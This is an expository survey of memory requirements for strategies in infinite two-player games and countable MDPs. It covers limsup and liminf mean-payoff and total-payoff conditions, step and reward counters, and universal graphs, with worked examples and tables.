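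A reward counter is enough for limsup MP ≥ 0, since Player 1 can always bring the sum back to 0. It is not enough for limsup TP = +∞, because Player 2 can choose i so that the sum in t is −5 in every round. Player 1, who sees only the sum, then gives the same answer every time, and the sum stays bounded. With a step counter as well, Player 1 can win by raising the sum to at least the number of steps taken.

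### When large losses take time

Bose and colleagues also unfold the matching game into a finitely branching graph. The following graph does this by turning each choice of a number into a climb:

- Player 2 controls the states s₀, s₁, s₂, …. In sᵢ, Player 2 can climb to sᵢ₊₁ with reward 1 or leave for t₀ with reward −2i.
- Player 1 controls the states t₀, t₁, t₂, …. In tⱼ, Player 1 can climb to tⱼ₊₁ with reward −1 or leave for s₀ with reward 2j.

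Player 2's climb and exit from sᵢ together lower the sum by i, and Player 1's climb and exit from tⱼ together raise it by j. A player who climbs forever loses, because the average tends to 1 if Player 2 does so and to −1 if Player 1 does.

Finite memory is still not enough for Player 1. The memory state on arrival in t₀ determines how far Player 1 climbs, so only finitely many heights are possible. If one of these climbs never ends, Player 1 loses once that climb starts. Otherwise, let J be the greatest height. Player 2 always leaves from sⱼ₊₁ with j = J, so every round lowers the sum by at least 1 and takes at most 2J + 3 steps. The limsup average is then at most −1/(2J + 3).

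A step counter is now enough. If Player 1 arrives in t₀ after n steps, Player 2 has just climbed at most n − 1 steps, so the last loss was at most n − 1. Player 1 therefore climbs to height 2n and leaves. In tⱼ after m steps, Player 1 can work out that the climb began at step m − j, so no other memory is necessary. A play that starts in s₀ might go like this:

| Move | Step | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
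| Player 2 leaves from s₃ | 4 | −3 | −0.75 |
| Player 1 leaves from t₈ | 13 | 5 | 0.38 |
| Player 2 leaves from s₁₀₀ | 114 | −95 | −0.83 |
| Player 1 leaves from t₂₂₈ | 343 | 133 | 0.39 |

Each time Player 1 leaves, the sum has risen by at least n + 1 since the start of the round, and 3n + 1 steps have passed in total, so the average is above 1/3. On this graph, Player 1 can therefore win all six limsup conditions with a step counter, but none of them with finite memory.

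### The step-counter theorem

For two of the six conditions, limsup MP ≥ 0 and limsup TP = +∞, Bose and colleagues prove that if Player 1 can win from a given state of a finitely branching graph, Player 1 can do so with a strategy that depends only on the current state and the number of steps taken.

The proof for limsup MP ≥ 0 uses the open goals from the second section. A play meets goal m if its average is at least −1/m at some step after step m, and it wins exactly when it meets every goal. On a finitely branching graph, a winning strategy meets each open goal by some fixed deadline.

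A winning strategy may depend on the whole history, and the next step is to remove this dependence. Two histories with the same length and final state can have different sums, but any given continuation adds the same amount to both. So a continuation that meets the goal after the history with the lower sum also meets it after the other. Player 1 can therefore play as if the current history had the lowest sum.

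Suppose the current goal is an average of at least −1/4 and the deadline is step 12, where the goal requires a sum of at least −3. Player 1 may reach a state u after 10 steps with a sum of −4 or −9, and in neither case has the goal been met yet. One exit from u gives the rewards 2 and 0, and the other gives 0 and 6.

| Sum in u | After rewards 2, 0 | After rewards 0, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −2 (goal met) | 2 (goal met) |
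| −9 | −7 (goal missed) | −3 (goal met) |

If the sum is −4, Player 1 could meet the goal one step earlier by taking the exit that gives 2 first. But the other exit meets the deadline in both cases, so Player 1 can take it without knowing the sum.

Each state has a *critical sum* at each step, which is the lowest sum from which Player 1 can still force the goal by the deadline. At the deadline, this is the sum that the goal requires. Earlier critical sums follow by working backwards one step at a time. In Player 1's states, the critical sum is the lowest sum that any outgoing edge requires, and in Player 2's states, it is the highest. In the example, the critical sum in u at step 10 is −9.

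Player 1 can now fix the strategy in blocks of steps:

1. Take the deadline for goal 1 and compute the critical sums up to that step, using only states from which Player 1 can still win the whole game. In each of these states and at each step, choose the best edge. The sum at the start is at least the critical sum, because a winning strategy exists that meets the deadline. It stays at or above the critical sum until Player 1 meets the goal.
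2. At the deadline, there are only finitely many possible histories, because the graph is finitely branching. All of them end in states from which Player 1 can win. Each has its own deadline for goal 2, and Player 1 uses the latest one.
3. Compute new critical sums up to this deadline, choose the best edges, and continue with goal 3, and so on.

Later blocks never change the choices in earlier ones, so this defines a strategy for the whole infinite game. It meets every goal, and each choice depends only on the state and the step. For limsup TP = +∞, the same argument works with the goals "the sum is at least m at some step after step m".

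The proof uses prefix-independence when Player 1 has met a goal early. The sum may then fall far below the critical sum before the deadline, but this does no harm because whether Player 1 can still win depends only on the current state.

The argument also requires that histories of equal length can be ranked. This fails if the earlier left-or-right game, in which Player 1 names the side that Player 2 took, is repeated forever and Player 1 wins when infinitely many answers are correct. The graph is finite, and the winning condition is prefix-independent and consists of infinitely many open goals. But the answer that is right after "left" is wrong after "right", so neither history is better than the other. Player 2 can beat any strategy that uses only a step counter by going to the side that Player 1 will not name.

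By duality, the theorem also covers Player 2 in games on finitely branching graphs where Player 1 needs liminf MP > 0 or liminf TP > −∞. If Player 2 can win such a game, Player 2 can win it with a step counter.

### Why total payoff at least 0 is different

The condition limsup TP ≥ 0 also splits into open goals, where goal m is to have a sum of at least −1/m at some step after step m. Histories of equal length can be ranked by their sums as before. But the condition is not prefix-independent, so whether Player 1 can still win depends on the sum as well as the state. Player 1 must keep a win possible from histories that have already met the current goal, and the move that does this may be wrong for histories that have not met it.

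Bose and colleagues give an example in which Player 1 must do the opposite of what Player 2 has just done. The same is true in the following game. It begins with a reward of −1, followed by rounds 1, 2, 3 and so on. In round n, Player 2 chooses between a *spike*, with rewards n and then −(n + 1), and a *rest*, with rewards 0 and 0. Player 1 then chooses between the same two options. Each round has its own states, but both of Player 2's choices in a round lead to the same state.

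If each earlier round contained exactly one spike, the sum at the start of round n is −n. A spike then lifts it to 0 and drops it to −(n + 1). In round 3, the four possible outcomes are:

| Player 2 | Player 1 | Sums during the round |
|---|---|---|
| spike | rest | 0, −4, −4, −4 |
| rest | spike | −3, −3, 0, −4 |
| spike | spike | 0, −4, −1, −5 |
| rest | rest | −3, −3, −3, −3 |

Player 1 wins with one bit of memory by alternating spikes and rests. The sum then reaches 0 once in every round and ends each round one lower than it ended the previous round.

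Each state in this game can occur at only one step, so a step counter adds nothing. A strategy with only a step counter is a fixed list of spikes and rests, one per round. If the list contains no spikes, Player 2 always rests and the sum stays at −1. If the list contains a spike, Player 2 spikes in every round. In the round of Player 1's first spike, the sum falls one lower than it should. It never recovers, because every later round also contains at least one spike. All later spikes therefore end at −1 or lower, and Player 1 loses.

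The proof of the step-counter theorem breaks down at Player 1's choice in each round. In round 3, Player 1 arrives with a sum of −4 after a spike, having met the goal, or with −3 after a rest, having not met it. The history with the higher sum is thus the one that has yet to meet the goal. Resting is safe after either history, meaning Player 1 can still win afterwards, but a player who always makes the safe choice may never visit 0 again.

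### One extra bit

Bose and colleagues prove that a step counter and one bit are always enough for limsup TP ≥ 0 on finitely branching graphs. Player 1 uses the bit to remember whether to pursue the current goal or only to keep a win possible.

A pair of a state and a sum is *safe* if Player 1 can still win from it. If a state is safe with one sum, it is also safe with every higher sum. From a fixed start state, only finitely many sums are possible at each step, so if at least one of them is safe for a given state, there is a lowest safe sum for that state and step.

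At the start of a block, Player 1 sets the bit to "pursue" and aims for a step at which the sum is at least −1/m and the position is safe. A higher sum is still always better, so Player 1 can compute critical sums for this target and follow the best edges, as in the step-counter theorem.

Player 1 can't see the sum, but can still tell when to stop pursuing. At some states and steps, the critical sum meets the target. The actual sum is at least as high when the play arrives there, so Player 1 must have met the target and changes the bit to "protect". At the deadline, the critical sum meets the target at every state the play can be in. Player 1 may meet the target earlier without noticing, but this does not matter, because following the best edges leads to another step at which the target is met.

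In "protect" mode, Player 1 chooses an edge that keeps the lowest safe sum safe. The same edge keeps all higher safe sums safe, so again Player 1 does not need to know the sum. Player 2 cannot move from a safe position to an unsafe one, because then Player 1 could not have won from the first position. All possible histories are therefore safe at the deadline. Player 1 then sets the bit back to "pursue" and starts the next block with a new deadline.

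In the game with spikes, each block is one round and the target is a sum of 0. If Player 2 spikes, Player 1 meets the target and rests in "protect" mode. If Player 2 rests, Player 1 stays in "pursue" mode and spikes.

For limsup MP ≥ 0, Player 1 doesn't need the bit because any move to a state from which Player 1 can win is safe. The edges for pursuing the goal lead to such states, so Player 1 can also use them after meeting the goal.

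*Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2019) shows that a step counter and one bit also suffice for ε-optimal strategies for Büchi conditions in countable MDPs. *Strategy Complexity of Büchi and Transience Objectives in Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2025), by the same researchers, extends this result to concurrent stochastic games.

### Several start states

For limsup MP ≥ 0 and limsup TP = +∞, a single step-counter strategy wins from every state from which Player 1 can win. If we treat each pair of a state and a step count as one state, the strategies for different start states are memoryless. Player 1 can then merge them as described in the first section, because the conditions are prefix-independent.

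This is not possible for limsup TP ≥ 0. Take the states t₀, t₁, t₂, … from before, where Player 1 climbs with reward −1 and leaves tⱼ with reward 2j, but let all rewards after leaving be 0. Add start states u₁, u₂, u₃, …, with an edge of reward −n from uₙ to t₀. Player 1 can win from every uₙ by climbing to tₙ and leaving there, which brings the sum back to 0. But every play reaches t₀ after one step, so a strategy with a step counter and finite memory can leave from only finitely many of the states tⱼ. If t_J is the highest of these, the strategy loses from every uₙ with n > J.

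Each state has at most two successors, so the graph is finitely branching. The theorem still holds because Player 1 can use a different strategy for each start state. From u₇, for example, Player 1 can climb to t₇.

### What fails with infinite branching

The proofs use finite branching to show that deadlines exist and that there is a lowest possible sum for each state and step. The matching game has no such lowest sum, since Player 2 can make the sum in t as low as desired in a single step. This game is a counterexample to the theorems for infinitely branching graphs, even if Player 1 has any finite amount of memory in addition to the step counter.

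Deadlines may also not exist, even when the rewards are small. Suppose Player 2 first chooses a number n, and the play then passes through n edges with reward −1 before reaching a loop with reward 1. Player 1 always wins limsup TP = +∞, but no fixed step works as a deadline for the first goal for every n.

With infinite branching, a limsup condition can require more memory than the corresponding liminf condition, even though it is easier to satisfy. Casares and colleagues showed that liminf TP = +∞ needs no memory on any graph with integer rewards. In the matching game, Player 1 needs infinite memory for limsup TP = +∞, since Player 2 can keep pulling the sum below 0. Player 1 loses this game under liminf however much memory they have, so the game doesn't show how much memory liminf requires.

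### The strict limsup conditions

Three of the six limsup conditions are strict: limsup MP > 0, limsup TP > 0 and limsup TP > −∞. The climbing game shows that all three can require infinite memory on finitely branching graphs. When the rewards are integers or fractions with bounded denominators, the result for limsup TP ≥ 0 carries over to limsup TP > 0, so a step counter and one bit are enough.

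It is open whether a step counter, with or without finite memory, is enough for limsup MP > 0, for limsup TP > −∞, or for limsup TP > 0 with arbitrary fractions. No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to contain an answer.

The difficulty is that Player 1 may be able to win without guaranteeing any fixed positive margin. Suppose Player 2 climbs through states p₁, p₂, p₃, … with reward 1 per step and can leave pᵢ for a loop with reward 1/i. The average converges to 1 if Player 2 climbs forever and to 1/i if Player 2 leaves at pᵢ, so limsup MP > 0 always holds. But for every c > 0, Player 2 can make the limsup average smaller than c by climbing far enough before leaving.

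The step-counter theorem applies to limsup MP ≥ c for each fixed c, after subtracting c from every reward. It therefore gives Player 1 a strategy from every state where Player 1 can guarantee some positive c, but p₁ is not such a state. Player 1 has no choices to make in this small game, but in a larger one Player 1 would have to act before knowing which margin to aim for. The goals used in the proof depend on that margin, so Player 1 would have no fixed list of them to work through. The same problem arises for limsup TP > −∞, where Player 2 can influence how low the level is that the sum keeps returning to.

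## Liminf conditions on infinite graphs without chance

The memory Player 1 needs on an infinite graph depends on the liminf condition. On any graph, Player 1 needs no memory for liminf MP > 0 or, if rewards are integers, for liminf TP > −∞ and liminf TP = +∞. For liminf TP ≥ 0 and liminf TP > 0, a step counter with finite memory may not be enough, even on finitely branching graphs. How much memory liminf MP ≥ 0 needs is partly open.

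### Credits

Suppose Player 1 has a winning strategy for liminf TP > −∞ that depends on the whole history, on a graph with integer rewards. An integer c ≥ 0 is a *credit* for a history if the rewards after it never add up to less than −c as long as Player 1 follows the strategy. At least one history has a credit. Otherwise Player 2 could extend any history until the sum reaches a new low, then repeat this forever and drive the liminf to −∞.

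Player 1 can use credits to choose which history to imitate. Suppose a single state has the loops −1 and +1, and Player 1 alternates between them. The lowest credit is 1 before a −1 and 0 before a +1. If Player 1 always copies the move this strategy makes when the credit is lowest, Player 1 takes the +1 loop every time and needs no memory.

The same rule works on larger graphs. For each state, Player 1 picks a history that ends there with the lowest credit, and always makes the move that the strategy makes after that history. If the lowest credit in a state is c and the next edge has reward r, the lowest credit in the next state is at most c + r. Credits are never negative, so the sum of the rewards from that state on never falls below −c.

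Some histories may have no credit. For example, if Player 2 is about to choose how much Player 1 loses, no number is large enough to cover every possible loss. Each history therefore also gets a rank. Histories with a credit get rank 0. A history gets rank 1 if it has a credit for the part of the play before rank 0 begins, and higher ranks are defined in the same way. The ranks may have to continue past all finite numbers, so they are *ordinals*, which extend the counting numbers. After 0, 1, 2, … comes ω, then ω + 1, and so on. Every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

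Player 1 now picks the history with the lowest rank, breaking ties by lowest credit. The rank never rises, so it is eventually constant. From then on, the credits keep the sum above a fixed level.

### Universal graphs

The pairs of a rank and a credit form a graph of their own. An edge with reward r leads from (λ, c) to (λ′, c′) if λ′ < λ, or if λ′ = λ and c′ ≤ c + r. This graph has three useful properties:

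- Every infinite path in it satisfies liminf TP > −∞.
- With enough ranks, it is *universal* for graphs up to a given size. Any such graph on which all paths satisfy the condition fits into it, with each edge going to an edge with the same reward.
- It is *well-ordered*, so every set of nodes has a lowest one, and *monotone*, so an edge remains an edge if we raise its start or lower its end.

In *Characterizing Positionality in Games of Infinite Duration over Infinite Graphs*, Ohlmann (2022) proves that a player needs no memory for any condition that has such graphs for every size. The proof maps the tree of all histories possible under a winning strategy into the universal graph and imitates the lowest history in each state, as above. The converse holds for conditions with a neutral reward, which can be added or removed anywhere without changing the winner.

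For liminf MP > 0, Ohlmann uses pairs (m, t) of whole numbers with m ≥ 1 and t ≥ 0. An edge with reward r leads from (m, t) to (m′, t′) if m′ < m, or if m′ = m and t′ ≤ t + m·r − 1. Since t cannot become negative, the rewards over n steps with the same m sum to at least (n − t)/m, where t is the value at the start of those steps. The value of m can fall only finitely often, so the liminf average is at least 1/m for the final m.

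Every winning strategy leads to a history after which such a bound holds, for some fixed m and t. Otherwise Player 2 could bring the average payoff since the start of the play down to 1 or less, then to 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the liminf would be at most 0. The proof again uses ranks for the other histories.

Ohlmann and Skrzypczak prove the same result differently. Liminf MP > 0 holds exactly when, for some n, the sum stays bounded below after we subtract 1/n from every reward, so it is a countable union of conditions of the type liminf TP > −∞. They prove that a countable union of conditions needs no memory if each condition is prefix-independent, belongs to Σ⁰₂, has a neutral reward and needs no memory itself. Eryk Kopczyński had conjectured that unions of prefix-independent conditions never create a need for memory. Alexander Kozachinskiy disproved this for finite graphs, but the general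 question for infinite graphs remained open.

Ohlmann notes that, for liminf MP > 0, the universal graph for integer rewards also works for all real rewards. If Player 1 can secure an average of at least 1/m, rounding every reward down to a multiple of 1/(2m) still leaves an average of at least 1/(2m).

Player 1 can need memory to ensure liminf TP > −∞ when a state has infinitely many edges. Suppose the only state has loops with rewards −1/2, −1/4, −1/8 and so on. Player 1 wins by taking each loop once, since the sum never falls below −1, but repeating any one loop sends the sum to −∞. If each of Player 1's states has finitely many edges, then in each state some edge requires the least starting credit. Player 1 can always take that edge and so needs no memory, even with real rewards.

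### Sums that tend to infinity

Liminf TP = +∞ means that the sum tends to +∞. In 2024, Bose and colleagues left open whether a step counter is enough for this condition. Casares and colleagues later proved that Player 1 needs no memory on any graph with integer rewards. In 2026 they corrected a flaw that GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model, had helped them find in the first version of the proof.

Besides having enough credit, Player 1 must avoid returning to the same sum infinitely often, because a play with reward 0 forever needs no credit and still loses. The proof therefore tracks how many returns are still possible at each level.

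It starts from a history after which every continuation has a positive sum. Such a history exists, since otherwise Player 2 could string together continuations with sums of 0 or less. Let s be the sum of the rewards since then. Each later history gets a tuple with s + 1 entries, numbered from 0 to s. Entry k bounds how many more times the sum can be k or less, counting the present moment. If the sums are 2, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 and then keep rising, the tuples are:

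| Sum | Tuple |
|---|---|
| 2 | (0, 1, 4) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 3) |
| 1 | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) |

The tuples decrease in dictionary order, which compares two tuples at the first entry where they differ and places a tuple before any longer tuple that begins with it. If Player 2 can still choose how often the sum will return to a level, the corresponding entry is an infinite ordinal such as ω.

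The nodes of the universal graph are all finite tuples of ordinals up to a given size. An edge with reward r leads from u to u′ if u′ has fewer than |u| + r entries, where |u| is the number of entries of u, or if u′ has exactly |u| + r entries and comes earlier than u in dictionary order.

Every infinite path in this graph has a sum that tends to +∞. If the first case occurs infinitely often, the sum minus the length grows by at least 1 each time, and since the length is never negative, the sum tends to +∞. Otherwise, the length eventually changes by exactly the reward at each step, while the tuples keep decreasing. If some length n occurred infinitely often, the tuples of length n would form an infinite decreasing sequence, which is impossible for tuples of a fixed length. The length therefore tends to +∞, and so does the sum.

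Dictionary order is not a well-order on tuples of all lengths, because the sequence (1), (0, 1), (0, 0, 1), … decreases forever. Casares and colleagues therefore rank the nodes by length first and use dictionary order only to break ties. As a result, Player 1 imitates a history with a short tuple, that is, one with a low sum.

The theorem also covers fractions with bounded denominators, since scaling turns them into integers. With arbitrary fractions, the theorem fails on some uncountable graphs. Suppose Player 2 starts each round at a top vertex by choosing any countable ordinal. At each ordinal, Player 1 chooses some n ≥ 1 and receives a reward of −2⁻ⁿ. Player 2 then either moves to a smaller ordinal or returns to the top, which gives Player 1 a reward of 1. Every round ends, because ordinals cannot decrease forever.

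Player 1 wins with a step counter by giving up 2⁻ⁿ at step n, which is at most 1 in total. A strategy without memory assigns a fixed n to each ordinal. There are uncountably many countable ordinals, so Player 1 must use some n at infinitely many of them. Player 2 visits 2ⁿ of these in decreasing order in every round. Player 1 loses 1 and gains 1 back each round, so the sum keeps returning to 0. The theorem of Casares and colleagues does not settle the case of countable graphs with arbitrary fractions.

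### A game in which Player 1 must wait

Two games by Bose and colleagues show that total payoff with threshold 0 behaves very differently. In the first, Player 2 starts in s₀ and can move along the row s₀, s₁, s₂, … with reward 1 per step, or drop from sₖ to tₖ over 2k + 1 edges with reward −1 each. In tᵢ, Player 1 can either leave with reward i, after which all rewards are 0, or wait, which leads to tᵢ₊₁ over three edges with reward 0 each.

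After a drop from sₖ, the sum in tₖ is k − (2k + 1) = −k − 1. If Player 1 waits d times and then leaves, the final sum is d − 1. Player 1 thus wins liminf TP ≥ 0 by waiting once and liminf TP > 0 by waiting twice. (If Player 2 never drops, the sum tends to +∞.)

All paths to a given state have the same length, so a step counter adds nothing. It cannot tell Player 1 which of these cases has occurred in t₅:

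| Player 2 dropped from | Step | Sum in t₅ | Sum after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₅ | 16 | −6 | −1 |
| s₄ | 16 | −5 | 0 |
| s₃ | 16 | −4 | 1 |

A player with only a step counter must decide in advance whether to leave from each tᵢ. If they never leave, the sum stays negative. If they plan to leave from some tᵢ, Player 2 drops from sᵢ and the final sum is −1. The sums are eventually constant, so the limsup conditions with threshold 0 give the same result.

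### A game that defeats any finite memory

In the second game, the number of times that Player 1 must wait depends on Player 2's first choice. The row s₀, s₁, s₂, … now has reward 0, and a drop from sₖ to tₖ takes 2k + 3 steps with a total reward of −2(k + 1). In tᵢ, Player 1 can leave with reward i + 1 or wait. If Player 1 waits, Player 2 chooses a number j ≥ 1 and moves the token to tᵢ₊ⱼ. Player 2 does this by climbing j steps with reward 1 each and then coming down over 2j steps with a total reward of 1 − 2j. The climb keeps the graph finitely branching, and each wait changes the sum by 1 − j.

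Suppose Player 2 drops from s₂ and then jumps by 1, 4 and 2:

| Waits so far | State | Step | Sum | Sum after leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | t₂ | 9 | −6 | −3 |
| 1 | t₃ | 12 | −6 | −2 |
| 2 | t₇ | 24 | −9 | −1 |
| 3 | t₉ | 30 | −10 | 0 |

The length of the jumps does not affect the last column, since a longer jump subtracts from the sum the same amount that it adds to the reward for leaving. After a drop from sₖ and d waits, leaving always gives d − k − 1, so Player 1 wins liminf TP ≥ 0 by waiting k + 1 times and then leaving. If Player 2 climbs forever during a jump, the sum tends to +∞, and if Player 2 never drops, it stays at 0.

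The jumps prevent Player 1 from estimating the number of waits. If every wait led from tᵢ to tᵢ₊₁, Player 1 would have to leave from t₂ₖ₊₁ or later, and three memory states would be enough to do this. Player 1 could mark the states t₁, t₃, t₇, t₁₅ and so on, where each index is twice the previous one plus 1, and leave at the second mark reached after the drop.

With jumps, no finite memory is enough, and a step counter does not help because every path to tₖ takes 3(k + 1) steps. Suppose Player 1's strategy has K memory states. For every pair i < j, Bose and colleagues label the jump from tᵢ to tⱼ with two pieces of information:

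1. In which memory states Player 1 would leave from tᵢ.
2. How the jump changes each memory state.

There are at most 2ᴷ · Kᴷ labels, which is 16 for K = 2. The *infinite Ramsey theorem* states that if we label all pairs of natural numbers with finitely many labels, there is an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same label. Player 2 takes such a set and chooses from it an infinite sequence ℓ₀ < ℓ₁ < ℓ₂ < … of numbers that are at least K, with no two consecutive. Player 2 drops from the state of the first row with number ℓ₀ and always jumps to the next number in the sequence.

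Every jump now changes the memory according to the same rule, and Player 1 leaves in the same memory states everywhere. If Player 1 leaves after d < K waits, the final sum is d − ℓ₀ − 1, which is negative because ℓ₀ ≥ K. If Player 1 waits K times, the next memory state has already occurred, so the memory cycles from then on and Player 1 never leaves. Each jump has length at least 2 and lowers the sum by at least 1, so liminf TP is −∞.

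Player 1 therefore cannot win liminf TP ≥ 0 with only a step counter and finite memory. Adding an initial edge with reward 1 gives the same result for liminf TP > 0, since Player 1 then also wins if Player 2 never drops.

For limsup TP ≥ 0, one bit is enough on the same graph, by the previous section's theorem on step counters with one extra bit. A long jump first lifts the sum, and if it is long enough, the sum reaches 0 before it falls again. Reaching 0 in this way counts for limsup but not for liminf. If Player 2 avoids such long jumps, the state's number again gives Player 1 a lower bound on the number of waits.

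### What a reward counter can do

A reward counter is enough for Player 1 in this game, who leaves from tᵢ as soon as the sum is at least −(i + 1). For integer rewards, a reward counter is enough on every graph, even with infinite branching. If we make the sum part of the state, liminf TP ≥ 0 holds exactly when the play visits states with a negative sum only finitely often. This is a co-Büchi condition, and Ohlmann gives a well-ordered universal graph for it, so Player 1 needs no further memory. The same argument works for liminf TP > 0, which for integers means that the sum is eventually at least 1.

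If rewards can be arbitrary fractions, a reward counter is not always enough. Suppose Player 1 repeatedly chooses a number n and receives reward −1/n, then +1/n. Liminf TP ≥ 0 requires n to tend to infinity, but the sum is 0 before every choice, so a player whose choice depends only on the sum always chooses the same n. A step counter is enough in this game, so neither counter is always better than the other.

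### The open case of mean payoff at least 0

Liminf MP ≥ 0 has the same winner as liminf TP > −∞ on every finite graph, but on infinite graphs Player 1 may need infinite memory to win liminf MP ≥ 0. Ohlmann and Skrzypczak show this with a graph in which Player 1 must make longer and longer round trips. In a similar graph, Player 1 controls the states u₀, u₁, u₂, … and can climb from uₙ to uₙ₊₁ with reward −1 or return from uₙ to u₀ with reward n − 1. A round trip to uₙ changes the sum by −1 and takes n + 1 steps.

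If Player 1 goes to u₁, then u₂, then u₃ and so on, the sum after n trips is −n and n(n + 3)/2 steps have passed. After 100 trips the average is about −0.019, and its lowest value during the next trip is about −0.038. Both values tend to 0 as the number of trips grows, so Player 1 wins. With finite memory, Player 1 either climbs forever and gets an average of −1, or uses only finitely many heights, in which case the average converges to −1/(J + 1) or lower, where J is the greatest height used.

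A step counter is enough in this graph, because Player 1 can make the length of each trip depend on the number of steps taken before it. In their conclusion, Bose and colleagues list as an open question whether a step counter, alone or with finite memory, is always enough on finitely branching graphs. Mayr and Munday show that it is not always enough with chance, because a controller may need both a step counter and a reward counter.

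Ohlmann and Skrzypczak generalize the replacement of liminf MP ≥ 0 by the stricter condition liminf TP > −∞. They prove that if a prefix-independent condition needs no memory on finite graphs and has a suitable neutral reward, then some stricter condition has the same winner on every finite graph and needs no memory on any graph.

*Characterising memory in infinite games* (Casares and Ohlmann, 2022) extends universal graphs to players with some memory by allowing nodes that are neither higher nor lower than each other. If at most k nodes are mutually incomparable, k memory states are enough. *The memory of ω-regular and BC(Σ₂⁰) objectives* (2025) gives a matching class of automata for all conditions that combine finitely many Σ⁰₂ conditions with "and", "or" and "not". Liminf MP ≥ 0 is not among these, because it is exactly Π⁰₃.

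### The opponent's memory

By duality, Player 2 has a limsup condition in each of these games, with all rewards negated. The results on limsup conditions therefore give the memory that Player 2 needs. On finitely branching graphs with integer rewards, the following memory is enough for a player who can win, except where the table says otherwise:

| Player 1's condition | Memory for Player 1 | Player 2's condition, rewards negated | Memory for Player 2 |
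|---|---|---|---|
| liminf MP > 0 | none | limsup MP ≥ 0 | step counter |
| liminf TP > −∞ | none | limsup TP = +∞ | step counter |
| liminf TP = +∞ | none | limsup TP > −∞ | infinite, step counter open |
| liminf TP > 0 | reward counter | limsup TP ≥ 0 | step counter and one bit |
| liminf TP ≥ 0 | reward counter | limsup TP > 0 | step counter and one bit |
| liminf MP ≥ 0 | infinite, step counter open | limsup MP > 0 | infinite, step counter open |

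Player 2 may need infinite memory in every row, while Player 1 never needs memory in the first three. This difference cannot occur with a single payoff on a finite graph without chance. In the two rows with threshold 0 for the total payoff, Player 2 can use a reward counter instead, because the condition becomes a Büchi condition once the state includes the sum of rewards so far.

With infinite branching and integer rewards, Player 1 still needs no memory in the first three rows, but a step counter with finite memory is no longer enough for Player 2 in any row. Exchanging the players' roles in the matching game shows this. The reward counter is still enough for both players for total payoff with threshold 0 and integer rewards.

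## Liminf conditions in countable MDPs: how counters suffice

If chance replaces the opponent on an infinite graph, a step counter and a reward counter together are always enough for liminf MP ≥ 0. Mayr and Munday (2021), in *Strategy Complexity of Mean Payoff, Total Payoff and Point Payoff Objectives*, proved this along with similar results for point and total payoff, and a journal version followed in 2023. The controller wants the condition to hold with the highest possible probability. The table shows which memory is always enough for ε-optimal strategies, and for optimal strategies in the MDPs that have them:

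| Condition | Finitely branching, ε-optimal | Finitely branching, optimal | Infinitely branching, ε-optimal | Infinitely branching, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| liminf PP ≥ 0 | none | none | step counter | step counter |
| liminf TP ≥ 0 | reward counter | reward counter | both counters | both counters |
| liminf MP ≥ 0 | both counters | both counters | both counters | both counters |

The strategies are deterministic, and the rewards can be any real numbers. No counter in the table is superfluous. Without it, the controller can fall short even with randomisation and any finite amount of extra memory, and even if all rewards are integers. (The next section describes the MDPs that show this for mean payoff.)

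All entries come from two theorems about point payoff, one for each kind of branching. Mayr and Munday apply them to larger MDPs whose states already contain the counters.

### Writing the counters into the states

One example is an MDP with three states, a, b and c. The play starts in a, where a fair coin toss decides whether the move to b has reward +1 or −1. In b, the controller can return to a or move on to c, both with reward 0. State c has only a loop with reward 0.

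To handle total payoff, replace each state by one copy for every possible sum of rewards so far, and let each edge have the new sum as its reward. The edge from a to b with reward −1 then becomes, among others, an edge from (a, −1) to (b, −2) with reward −2. To handle mean payoff, make one copy for every possible pair of a step count and a sum, and let each edge have the new average as its reward. If the coin comes up −1 twice and the controller then stops, the play looks like this:

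| Step | Move | Reward | State with sum | New reward | State with step count and sum | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a → b | −1 | (b, −1) | −1 | (b, 1, −1) | −1 |
| 2 | b → a | 0 | (a, −1) | −1 | (a, 2, −1) | −1/2 |
| 3 | a → b | −1 | (b, −2) | −2 | (b, 3, −2) | −2/3 |
| 4 | b → c | 0 | (c, −2) | −2 | (c, 4, −2) | −1/2 |
| 5 | c → c | 0 | (c, −2) | −2 | (c, 5, −2) | −2/5 |

The original play fails liminf TP ≥ 0 but satisfies liminf MP ≥ 0. In the larger MDPs, the individual rewards show both facts. They stay at −2 when the state includes the sum, and tend to 0 when it includes both counters. Both conditions thus become liminf PP ≥ 0. The controller's choices and the probabilities are the same as before, so the value does not change.

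A memoryless strategy in a larger MDP whose states include these counters corresponds to a strategy that uses the counters in the original MDP. In the example, the controller can win liminf TP ≥ 0 almost surely by moving from (b, r) to c if r ≥ 0 and back to a otherwise. This strategy needs no memory in the larger MDP, but it needs a reward counter in the original three-state MDP.

The larger MDPs still have countably many states, even with real rewards, because only countably many finite paths leave the start state. Every copy of a state has as many successors as the original, so a finitely branching MDP stays finitely branching. If the states contain the step count, the graph is also *acyclic*, meaning no play returns to a state.

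The last column of the table shows why the point-payoff theorems must cover fractional rewards. Every reward in that column is negative, yet the play wins. With integer rewards, liminf PP ≥ 0 is a co-Büchi condition, and *Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2020) had already settled that case. For co-Büchi conditions, the controller needs no memory if the MDP is finitely branching or acyclic, and otherwise a step counter is enough.

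### Deadlines for infinitely many requirements

In an MDP whose states contain the step count, for every ε > 0 the controller has an ε-optimal memoryless strategy for liminf PP ≥ 0, even with infinite branching. To prove this, Mayr and Munday split the condition into infinitely many requirements. Requirement i is that from some time on, no reward is below −2⁻ⁱ.

1. Let v be the value of the start state, and let σ be a strategy, with any amount of memory, that satisfies liminf PP ≥ 0 with probability at least v − ε.
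2. On a play that meets requirement i, rewards below −2⁻ⁱ occur only finitely often. The probability that σ produces a play that meets the requirement but still has such a reward after step n tends to 0 as n grows. There is therefore a time nᵢ for which this probability is at most ε · 2⁻ⁱ.
3. Merge all requirements into one condition: for every i, no reward after step nᵢ is below −2⁻ⁱ. Under σ, the deadlines together cost at most ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/8 + … = ε, so σ satisfies the merged condition with probability at least v − 2ε.
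4. The merged condition is a *safety condition*, which means that the controller only has to avoid a fixed set of edges forever. Because the state contains the step count, the edge alone determines whether taking it breaks the condition.
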